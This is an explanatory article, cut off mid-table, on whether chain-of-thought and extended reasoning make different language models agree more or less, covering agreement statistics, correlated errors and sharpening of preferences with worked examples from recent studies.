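# Whether chain-of-thought and extended reasoning make different AI models converge or diverge in their choices

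## Agreement between models and the ways of adding reasoning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass some test. Many of these models let the user turn the reasoning on or off. It is unsettled whether the extra reasoning makes the choices of models from different developers more alike, less alike, or neither, and much depends on the kind of question.

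### Questions with one answer and questions with several

When a question has only one correct answer, any two models that answer it correctly must agree. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. If the width is w, then w² + (2w)² = 125, so w is 5 and the area is 50. The model answered 50 in all six set-ups, some of which encouraged reasoning and some of which forbade it.

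Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models whether one should push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that is heading for five workers. Two of the models disagreed, though neither had miscalculated anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered "not permissible", because the push uses an innocent person as a means. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered "permissible", because five lives count for more than one.

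The rectangle problem is well-posed, meaning that its stated facts and the accepted rules of inference fix one correct answer. Models that reason well should therefore converge on that answer, however they were trained. The footbridge problem is underdetermined because its answer depends on values that the question does not supply, so good reasoning alone does not lead models to the same answer. If they agree anyway, the agreement has another cause, perhaps overlapping training data.

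Agreement is therefore a poor guide to the kind of question being asked. All five of Madur's models approved of pulling a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of five. Philosophers argue about that case too, but as Madur points out, the usual textbook verdict was very probably in the models' training data. Two models can also disagree about a hard integral, even though it has exactly one value.

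Many questions are well-posed only if one accepts a convention about approximation. One problem in *IsoSci*, a set of paired science problems (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), is to find the pH of a 0.10 M solution of a weak acid whose dissociation constant is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The usual shortcut, pH = −log√(KₐC), gives 2.87, while the full equilibrium equation gives 2.88. The benchmark allows for such differences by giving numerical answers a tolerance of 2%.

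*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as its running example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nobody disputes the payoffs, and standard game theory recommends defection. But if the players know that they nearly always decide alike, decision theories disagree about how to choose. Causal decision theory still recommends defection, while evidential decision theory treats a player's own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate, so it can recommend cooperation. Reasoning could therefore help every model get the arithmetic right and still leave the models divided over which theory to follow.

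### Three comparisons that go by the same name

A study of "the effect of reasoning" may prompt a model to reason, compare one model with its thinking mode on and off, or compare a reasoning-trained model with a different model. These methods support quite different conclusions.

The oldest way to add reasoning is to include an instruction such as "Think step by step" in the prompt, then compare the answers with those given without it. The model stays the same, so a systematic difference comes from the instruction. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers that had used chain-of-thought prompting and also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy mainly in mathematics and logic, with much smaller gains on other tasks. However, accuracy can stay flat while many individual answers change, and it does not measure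 whether models have moved closer together on questions that have no correct answer.

The method's weak point is its baseline, because current models often reason without being asked. Lei and colleagues tested six models (three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash) with thinking mode off or at its minimum, and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text before the final answer contained visible inference. It did in about 5% of answers to yes/no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of open-ended answers. When the prompt told the models to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning", they still reasoned visibly in 62% of open-ended answers. With this prompt, accuracy on the open-ended tasks fell by about 15 percentage points across the five models whose thinking mode can be turned off completely.

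So a test of "no reasoning" against "reasoning" on open-ended questions may actually compare some reasoning with more reasoning, and a null result from it means little. Conversely, GPT-5.4 mostly gave bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions even when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Lei and colleagues measured only visible text, so their results don't show what a network computes without writing it down.

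Switching a model's thinking mode on and off allows a more controlled comparison. Qwen3 uses the same weights, the numerical parameters learnt in training, in both modes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, a 2026 paper, reports that the developers fine-tuned the flagship models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. When the user turns thinking off, the software starts the reply with an empty thinking block, after which the model has learnt to answer directly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3's two modes while holding the weights, prompt and sampling settings constant.

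A difference between a model's instant and thinking modes comes from switching modes, but not quite from reasoning alone, because the developers trained the model to answer in both modes. In instant mode, the model answers as it was trained to answer directly, which may differ from what it would have said in thinking mode with its reasoning removed.

The prompt can further shrink the contrast between thinking and non-thinking modes. Abdaljalil and colleagues rightly say that switching thinking on and off in the same model gives the cleanest support for causal claims about reasoning. But their prompt told the models to think step by step in both modes, so the switch added built-in thinking to reasoning that the prompt had already requested. Their finding that thinking mode adds less than five percentage points of accuracy in highly capable models applies to that narrower contrast. *AstroAlertBench*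 (2026) compared thinking with direct answers and found that thinking raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points when Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B sorted astronomical alerts into five classes. The tasks also differ, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the prompts.

The reasoning setting also works differently across models and hosting companies. In Madur's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning could be set to minimal but not turned off. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per call, while Qwen3.5-397B used 2,639. Althoubi describes a hosting company that accepted the thinking setting but ignored it, so both modes produced identical output. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) catalogues 42 models and has a separate category for those that accept a reasoning setting but produce no reasoning in the study's calls. A study therefore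 has to confirm that reasoning took place before reporting that it made no difference.

Measuring convergence requires turning reasoning on and off in several models and comparing how much they agree in each state. Doing this in a single model, even with nothing else changed, can reveal a verdict flip, which is a change in the model's majority answer when reasoning is on, but a flip can either increase or reduce agreement between models. In instant mode, Gemini 3 Flash was the only one of Madur's five models to approve of the push from the footbridge. If reasoning had flipped only Gemini's verdict, the five would have been unanimous. If it had flipped only GPT-5.5's, the four-to-one split would have become three to two.

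Most studies make an easier comparison, between a reasoning-trained model and a different model. This cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two may also differ, as Althoubi notes, in training data, post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour), scale and how they divide text into tokens. The results can also vary widely between benchmarks. In tests by Abdaljalil and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning-trained o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but trailed it by 24.7 points on their own benchmark.

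*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) contains an unusually clear case of a difference between models being mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models had suggested that reasoning badly damages a quality the paper calls "warm restraint", with score differences of −1.9 to −2.7. The same measurement on 11 models whose thinking can be switched on and off showed no significant fall in any of them and a significant rise in three. The pooled effect was +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57).

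*From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), a Korean benchmark paper, does not pair GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's o-series to measure the effect of reasoning, because outsiders do not know whether the models share an architecture. Papers differ on the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3.1, which share a base model but had separate post-training. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) treats them as a controlled comparison, whereas *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) excludes them from its reasoning on/off tests because their weights differ. Both choices are defensible. A shared base removes differences in pretraining, but it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training that taught the model to reason.

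Comparisons between different models show how the systems people choose between differ, and whether reasoning-trained models agree with each other more than other models do. A regulator worried about uniform advice may need this information, even though it does not identify what causes the agreement or difference.

### Agreement within a model and between models

A language model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. Within-model agreement is the degree to which its repeated answers match. Researchers estimate it by sampling several answers. Madur took three responses per question and setting, and Althoubi took eight. Cross-model agreement is how often different models give the same answer to a question. Researchers often compute it from each model's majority answer, which does not show how narrow the majority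 was.

For free text, which has no set options to count, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also distinguishes repetition within a model from similarity between models. It studies more than 70 models, compares responses across them using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, and finds a great deal of overlap.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models without reasoning training. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers from the same model to the same problem match. This probability was higher with thinking on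 for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on all five benchmarks tested.

Reasoning may make each model more likely to choose the option it already favoured, which is called sharpening. Two models with different favourites will then agree less often, so higher agreement within each model does not imply higher agreement between them.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It flatters models that give one answer most of the time. Suppose that two models each judge 100 cases, that each answers "permissible" on 90 of them, and that they agree on 84. The counts must then be these:

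| | Model B: permissible | Model B: not permissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: permissible | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Model A: not permissible | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two models that answered at random with these frequencies would both say "permissible" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the cases and both say "not permissible" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone yields agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was available:

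kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If each model had answered "permissible" on 50 of the 100 cases instead of 90, the same 84% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

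Kappa depends heavily on a few cases when answers are lopsided. If the models in the table had both answered "not permissible" on four cases instead of two, with the totals unchanged, raw agreement would have risen only to 88%, but kappa would have tripled to 0.33. Small studies with mostly one-sided verdicts therefore need wide error margins.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and tolerates missing answers:

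alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of answer pairs on the same case that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if one drew pairs at random from all the answers. The example has 180 answers of "permissible" and 20 of "not permissible", so expected disagreement is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Observed disagreement is 0.16, so alpha is about 0.12, close to kappa. Madur calculates alpha by treating five models as raters of the same moral cases.

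On problems with a correct answer, the expected agreement between models depends on their accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items, with a kappa of zero. If reasoning raises two models from 70% to 90% accuracy on yes/no questions and their errors remain independent, their raw agreement rises from 58% to 82%. This convergence would be real and noticeable to a user, but it would come entirely from both models being right more often.

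In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) warn that a measure that records only right and wrong counts two different wrong answers as agreement. They also warn that Cohen's kappa fits multiple-choice tests badly, because option A means something different in each question, so how often a model picks it gives little information. Their measure corrects for accuracy and compares the probabilities that two models assign to each option. Kappa and alpha are the natural choice for moral verdicts, because "permissible" means the same thing in every question and there is no answer key.

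### Why agreement matters when agents meet

Companies increasingly use models as agents that bid, trade or negotiate for someone, and these agents interact with one another. If two agents tend to choose alike, one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. Kundu and colleagues give this as the reason similar agents might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither can influence the other.

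The strength of that evidence depends on agreement beyond chance. Model B answers "permissible" in 90% of the 100 cases above. Its rate is 91% (82 of 90) when model A also answers "permissible" and 80% (8 of 10) when A answers "not permissible". This 11-point difference equals kappa, as it does whenever two models answer "permissible" at the same rate, and it shows a much weaker match between the models than their raw agreement of 84% suggests.

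When given no information about similarity, eight of the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected almost every time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Any two of those eight therefore agree almost perfectly, but this doesn't show whether one would cooperate if the other did.

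## The case that reasoning brings models together

A model that answers immediately makes slips and guesses, and many of its mistakes are ones other models don't make. One model drops a minus sign, while another overlooks a condition in the question. Reasoning gives each model a chance to catch its mistake, so models from rival companies should agree more often on the correct answer to a well-posed problem.

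A bolder version of the view adds that good reasoners come to resemble one another in general, so they would also share their remaining mistakes and their views on questions with no correct answer. Simple arithmetic supports the modest version, but the bolder one depends on what models do when they are not both right.

### How accuracy forces agreement

Suppose that two models answer the same questions with accuracies a and b. One is wrong on a share 1 − a of the questions and the other on a share 1 − b, so the questions that at least one of them misses cannot exceed (1 − a) + (1 − b). On all the rest, both are right and therefore agree:

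agreement ≥ a + b − 1

Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, whatever the pattern of their errors. For two models that are each right 60% of the time, the minimum is only 20%.

An expected value requires some assumptions about the errors. Let each question have m options, let the two models err independently, and let wrong answers spread evenly over the m − 1 wrong options. Both models are right on a share ab of the questions. Both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b), and there they pick the same option with probability 1/(m − 1). So:

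expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1)

With four options and both accuracies at 0.60, the expected agreement rate is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. With both at 0.95, it is 0.9025 + 0.0025/3, or about 0.90. Matching wrong answers contribute about five percentage points of agreement at the lower accuracy and less than a tenth of a point at the higher one. Almost all the convergence comes from questions that both models now get right.

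The formula also applies when only one model improves. A small increase in a changes expected agreement by that increase times [b − (1 − b)/(m − 1)], which is positive whenever b exceeds 1/m. A model that becomes more accurate by reasoning should therefore agree more often with any model that beats random guessing. If the other model guesses at random, the two are expected to agree on 1/m of the questions, regardless of the first model's accuracy.

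Accuracy has a stronger effect on agreement in larger groups of models. Five models that are each 60% accurate, with independent errors, are all correct on about 8% of questions. At 95% accuracy, they are all correct on 77%. Even in the worst case, where no two models err on the same question, they are all correct on 75%.

Models with a common origin are an exception. Two versions of one model might make identical mistakes at 60% accuracy and therefore always agree. If reasoning raised both to 95% accuracy but left them making mistakes on different questions, their agreement would fall to 90%. The prediction of convergence therefore applies to models whose errors overlapped fairly little before reasoning.

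### Where reasoning raises accuracy and where it lowers it

Reasoning usually raises accuracy in mathematics and logic, as Sprague and colleagues found for chain-of-thought prompts with an earlier generation of models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a later test of GPT-4.1 mini, a model without reasoning training. Students on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from it, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and by 6.9 points on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The majority answer changed from wrong to right two to five times as often as from right to wrong.

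Built-in thinking made a larger difference to Qwen3. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of a model's eight answers were correct. These made up 36.9% of problems in instant mode and 13.6% in thinking mode, averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes. By the arithmetic above, a drop that large should make otherwise unrelated models agree much more often.

Reasoning helps less on common-sense questions. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers. One asks whether a person whose internet connection is down should google the fix or phone the provider. Thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3% and that of GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0%. The effects varied widely by category. Claude gained 33.3 points on questions about social intent but lost 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase.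 GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics.

These category results are fragile. Each category has five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the paper's total of 300 responses per model implies three. If three is right, each category has 15 responses per model, and GPT-5.4's loss in physics amounts to four responses, most of which could come from a single question.

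Other benchmarks give firmer evidence of losses. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests two models with and without thinking on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it. Gemma4-31B's results hardly changed on the four tasks it had already nearly mastered. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, finds that reasoning helps most models translate and judge grammar. But Mistral Small 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.20 became much worse at judging grammar, with scores falling by 0.23 to 0.28 on a correlation scale whose maximum is 1. All three translated better with reasoning on, so it had not damaged their general command of the languages.

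*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests how well Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters follow instructions with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the pass rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Two models that fail on the same prompts without thinking could therefore fail on different prompts with it, even if their accuracy barely changes.

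Some errors persist despite reasoning and push every model in the same direction. *Wrong and More Confident* added an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam. Among its 38 models, those that reason by default had an accuracy of 66.5%, against 44.3% for those with no reasoning mode, but the passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points in each group. This comparison is between different models, so it cannot measure how reasoning affected any one of them, but the models that reason by default were clearly not especially resistant to the distraction.

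### When both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models' errors cluster, whereas the errors left over would be scattered if reasoning only removed independent slips. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

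On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match one time in three, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by chance.

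When two models both miss a question, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on 60% of the questions that both miss. The rate rises to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a developer adds only about two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate less, from about 40% to 45%, and sharing an architecture adds nearly eight points.

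In their third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The models' differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, but this is weaker evidence because the judgements are subjective. Any quirk in a human rating counts as the same "error" for every model that doesn't share it.

Goel and colleagues designed their similarity measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), to separate this kind of resemblance from shared accuracy. They calculate expected agreement with the formula above, except that a and b become the average probability each model assigns to the correct option. For observed agreement, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add the products for each question, and average the sums over all questions. CAPA then combines observed and expected agreement the same way kappa does.

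Comparing models by their probabilities avoids treating near-identical models as opposites. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost the same.

Correcting for accuracy can reverse an apparent convergence. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and agree on 55% of them, and treat each model as certain of its answers. Expected agreement is 0.413, so CAPA is (0.55 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or about 0.23. If both later reach 95% accuracy and agree on 92% of questions, expected agreement rises to 0.903 and CAPA falls to about 0.17. Their raw agreement has risen by 37 points, but they are less similar after adjusting for accuracy.

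Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Since CAPA already adjusts for the agreement that comes from more correct answers, the more capable models were also making more similar mistakes.

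### Tempting options and faulty questions

Both studies' baselines assume that all wrong options are equally attractive. This is rarely true of real tests, because their writers choose wrong options to look plausible. If one option draws 70% of wrong answers and two others draw 15% each, two unrelated models will give the same answer 54% of the time when both are wrong, not the 33% that the baseline assumes.

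More capable models may also give more similar answers partly because they guess less. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, finds that the very small Gemma 3 270M spread its errors evenly over the different kinds of wrong option, as random guessing would. Models that understand a question well enough to fall for its most plausible wrong answer will match more often than models that are guessing, even if they are not otherwise alike.

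Researchers in 2026 used more demanding baselines. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Models can share a tendency to favor or avoid certain answer positions, and GPT-4.1 picked option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Ding's baseline therefore kept the number of times each model wrongly chose each letter, but shuffled which questions those choices belonged to.

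| Models compared | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, average pair on Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, average pair on Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and the samples are very small. The result is also weak evidence about reasoning, because the Claude models reasoned internally even when asked for a direct answer, while GPT-4.1 had no reasoning training. The baseline doesn't account for an option being tempting because of its content.

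Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to give each question's wrong answers, and allowed for this when measuring shared failure. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than expected, pairs whose open-ended writing was closest in meaning scored 0.141, and those furthest apart scored 0.139.

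A different measure of the models' writing did predict shared failure. Tieman and Markou used a compression program to detect shared patterns in the order of characters, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. Pairs of models with the most patterns in common scored 0.167 for shared failure, and those with the fewest scored 0.086. This fits the idea that models inherit habits from overlapping training. However, the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so a question that is hard for every model still raises the score.

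*ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of unusual patient cases, also finds that pairs of clinical AI systems agreed more often than chance would predict. Across seven systems, pairs agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if their errors were independent. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. If the fracture was hard to see, that would explain the shared error without any deeper similarity between the systems, but a hospital that consulted a second system would still have missed it.

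Some published figures have no baseline. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but the level of agreement expected by chance depends on how many models fail. If only two fail and they guess among three wrong options, the more popular option will still hold two-thirds of their answers on average. The paper's voting result is easier to interpret. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer.

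Comparing models with people helps show how much the questions themselves contribute to models' shared errors. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. People got 78.8% right overall, but only 48.7% of the problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. Much of the models' shared failure must then come from features of the problems that also mislead people. Training could still be part of the cause, since models learn from text in which people make these mistakes.

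The answer key can also be at fault. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which a panel of four models gave a unanimous answer that was marked wrong. Two of the answers were right, but the grading had failed to recognise their form. In one of the other four cases, the models all followed the same convention and reported an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Ding likewise found that a few GPQA items appear ambiguous or mislabelled. On such items, better reasoning could lead every model to the same defensible answer, which the study would count as a shared error.

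### Reasoning or capability?

Models therefore do share errors, but less than the simplest baselines suggest, and it is much less clear that reasoning is the cause. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues compare models of different capability, not the same model with and without reasoning, so differences in size or training could also explain the trend. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An undisclosed common origin would easily explain so close a match, while extra reasoning probably would not.

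Several findings suggest that training makes models more alike. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They also found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of their result. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines 38 models and finds that more capable models' errors more often follow known human fallacies (a correlation of 0.36), although their logical accuracy is no better. Its possible explanations include training on flawed human reasoning and reinforcement learning from human ratings.

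Models can also share errors for reasons other than their accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that judge which of two responses is better. On a test called RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, while those of a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07. On a second test, about safety, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but the correlation between the errors of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was still 0.29 higher than that between the errors of the open-weight judges. The experiment does not identify what, besides accuracy, links these models.

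A direct test would compare models from several developers with reasoning off and on, counting how often each pair chooses the same wrong answer in each mode. The count would need to be limited to questions that both models miss in both modes, because reasoning corrects many errors and so changes which questions the models miss. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from Althoubi, who measured how often a single model's wrong answers to the same problem match. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B's probability of a match rose from 0.61 in instant mode to 0.74 in thinking mode. Thinking also left far fewer errors to compare. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems in instant mode but to only 25 in thinking mode. When Althoubi kept only the problems that a model had missed at least twice in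 both modes, matches were still more common with thinking in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

The effect of sharpening on agreement between models depends on whether they favour the same answers. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and each of two models gives its favourite 40% of the time when it is wrong and the other two 30% each. When both are wrong, they match about a third of the time, whether or not they share a favourite. If reasoning raises the favourite's share to 80% of each model's wrong answers and leaves 10% for each of the others, two models with the same favourite will match 66% of the time when both are wrong, and two with different favourites 17%.

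The studies of shared errors suggest that different models often tend towards the same wrong answers, so it is plausible that thinking makes their wrong answers match more. Althoubi has released the graded answer from every run, so comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off, would be a partial check that takes little work. However, two models from one developer do not represent the wider range of models well.

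*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) compared agreement among 34 models on radiology questions, first when they answered directly and then when they used a system that searches for relevant documents and reasons over them. With the system, agreement rose around a correct majority on 56% of questions, rose around a wrong majority on 7%, and fell on 18%. This is the pattern the accuracy arithmetic predicts, with a small amount of convergence on error. But the system changed both the documents and the reasoning, and reading relevant documents could by itself bring models together.

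This arithmetic doesn't apply where accuracy has no meaning. Overall agreement among Madur's five models on about 100 moral cases hardly changed between instant mode, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.781, and thinking mode, where it was 0.789, with margins of error of about 0.09 either way. If the models did move closer together on the disputed cases, fewer mistakes would not explain it. Fewer mistakes would also not explain unanimity on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice, because decision theorists disagree about which answer is correct.

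## The case that reasoning drives models apart on open questions

A rival view is that reasoning about an underdetermined problem, such as the footbridge case, elaborates a model's initial preference, because the reasoning has to draw on leanings the model already has. GPT-5.5 would write more about using people as means, Gemini 3 Flash would write more about the five workers, and the two models would become more confident in opposite answers.

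In this form, the view is mostly a reconstruction. The closest published statement is in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), which concludes that thinking seems to sharpen a model's "preferred ideation template". The paper does not claim that different models therefore move apart, and the two models tested moved towards the same template. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may fail to coordinate if they differ over which option stands out, but it does not attribute this difference to reasoning. For the full view to hold, reasoning must concentrate each model's answers on the option it favours, and different models must favour different options.

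### How sharpening changes agreement

Suppose that one model picks option k with probability pₖ and another picks it with probability qₖ. If they answer independently, both pick k with probability pₖqₖ. Adding up the options gives:

agreement = Σ pₖqₖ

In a hypothetical example, two models choose between options A and B, and reasoning sharpens each model's preference from a 60/40 split to a 95/5 split. If both favour A, the probability that they agree before reasoning is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If one favours A and the other B, it is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

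| | Agreement at 60/40 | Agreement at 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models favour A | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| One favours A, the other B | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Each model's most common answer stays the same in both rows, but agreement between models nearly doubles in one row and falls almost to zero in the other. A study that recorded only each model's most common answer would miss both changes.

If two models choose between A and B, with probabilities ½ + d and ½ + e of choosing A, they agree with probability ½ + 2de. This is above one half if the models lean the same way and below it if they lean opposite ways. Sharpening moves d and e further from zero without changing their signs, so it moves agreement further from one half in the same direction.

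On such questions, agreement rises by about 0.39 when the models share a favourite and falls by the same amount when they have opposite favourites. Average agreement therefore rises if they share a favourite on more than half of the questions.

Models converge more easily when a question has more options. Suppose there are five, and reasoning raises each model's top answer from 40% to 80% of its responses, with the rest split evenly. Agreement between two models rises from 0.25 to 0.65 on questions where they share a top answer, and falls from 0.19 to 0.09 where they don't. The gain is four times the loss, so average agreement stays the same if they share a top answer on one question in five. With m options, the break-even rate is 1/m, which is how often two models would share a top answer if each model's were chosen at random.

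This is a difficulty for the view because models that learn from overlapping text probably share favourites more often than that. Uniform sharpening would then raise their average agreement, even though they would disagree more often on questions where their favourites differ. To lower average agreement, reasoning would have to sharpen answers mainly on those questions, or change some of the models' favourites. Sharpening also cannot explain why thinking split Madur's models on some moral cases where they had been unanimous, because at least one model's majority answer must have changed.

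Reasoning could make a model more likely to give the same answer each time if the model weighs several considerations and goes with the majority. If each consideration independently has a 60% chance of favouring A, a model that weighs nine of them will choose A 73% of the time, and one that weighs 65 will choose it about 95% of the time.

But considerations in a chain of thought are rarely independent, because each sentence builds on the ones before it. If the first consideration sets the direction for all the others, the model will still choose A in 60% of its runs. It will give a longer and more confident argument each time, but its answers will vary as much from run to run as they did without reasoning. A one-sided chain of thought is therefore poor evidence of sharpening, which can be detected only by asking a model the same question many times.

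### Whether thinking narrows what models produce

Althoubi sampled Qwen3 repeatedly and found that thinking made its wrong answers match more often, but those problems had correct answers. The evidence on open tasks is less direct.

Chen and colleagues started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified a few earlier works that had probably led to its main idea. They gave language models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for one new research idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and model ideas into seven kinds of motivation, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure, and seven kinds of method. On 150 papers, its labels agreed well with those of two team members (average kappas of 0.84 and 0.81), though both could see its labels while judging.

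To measure how widely the ideas were spread, Chen and colleagues used normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ 7

Here pₖ is the share of ideas in category k. H is 1 when all seven categories are equally common and 0 when every idea falls into the same one. The team compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking off and on, changing nothing else. In the table, "bridging" means the idea is meant to connect separate lines of research, and "synthesis" means its method combines or unifies existing approaches.

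| Source of ideas | Bridging | Entropy of motivations | Synthesis | Entropy of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 12.1% | 0.926 | 5.1% | 0.920 |
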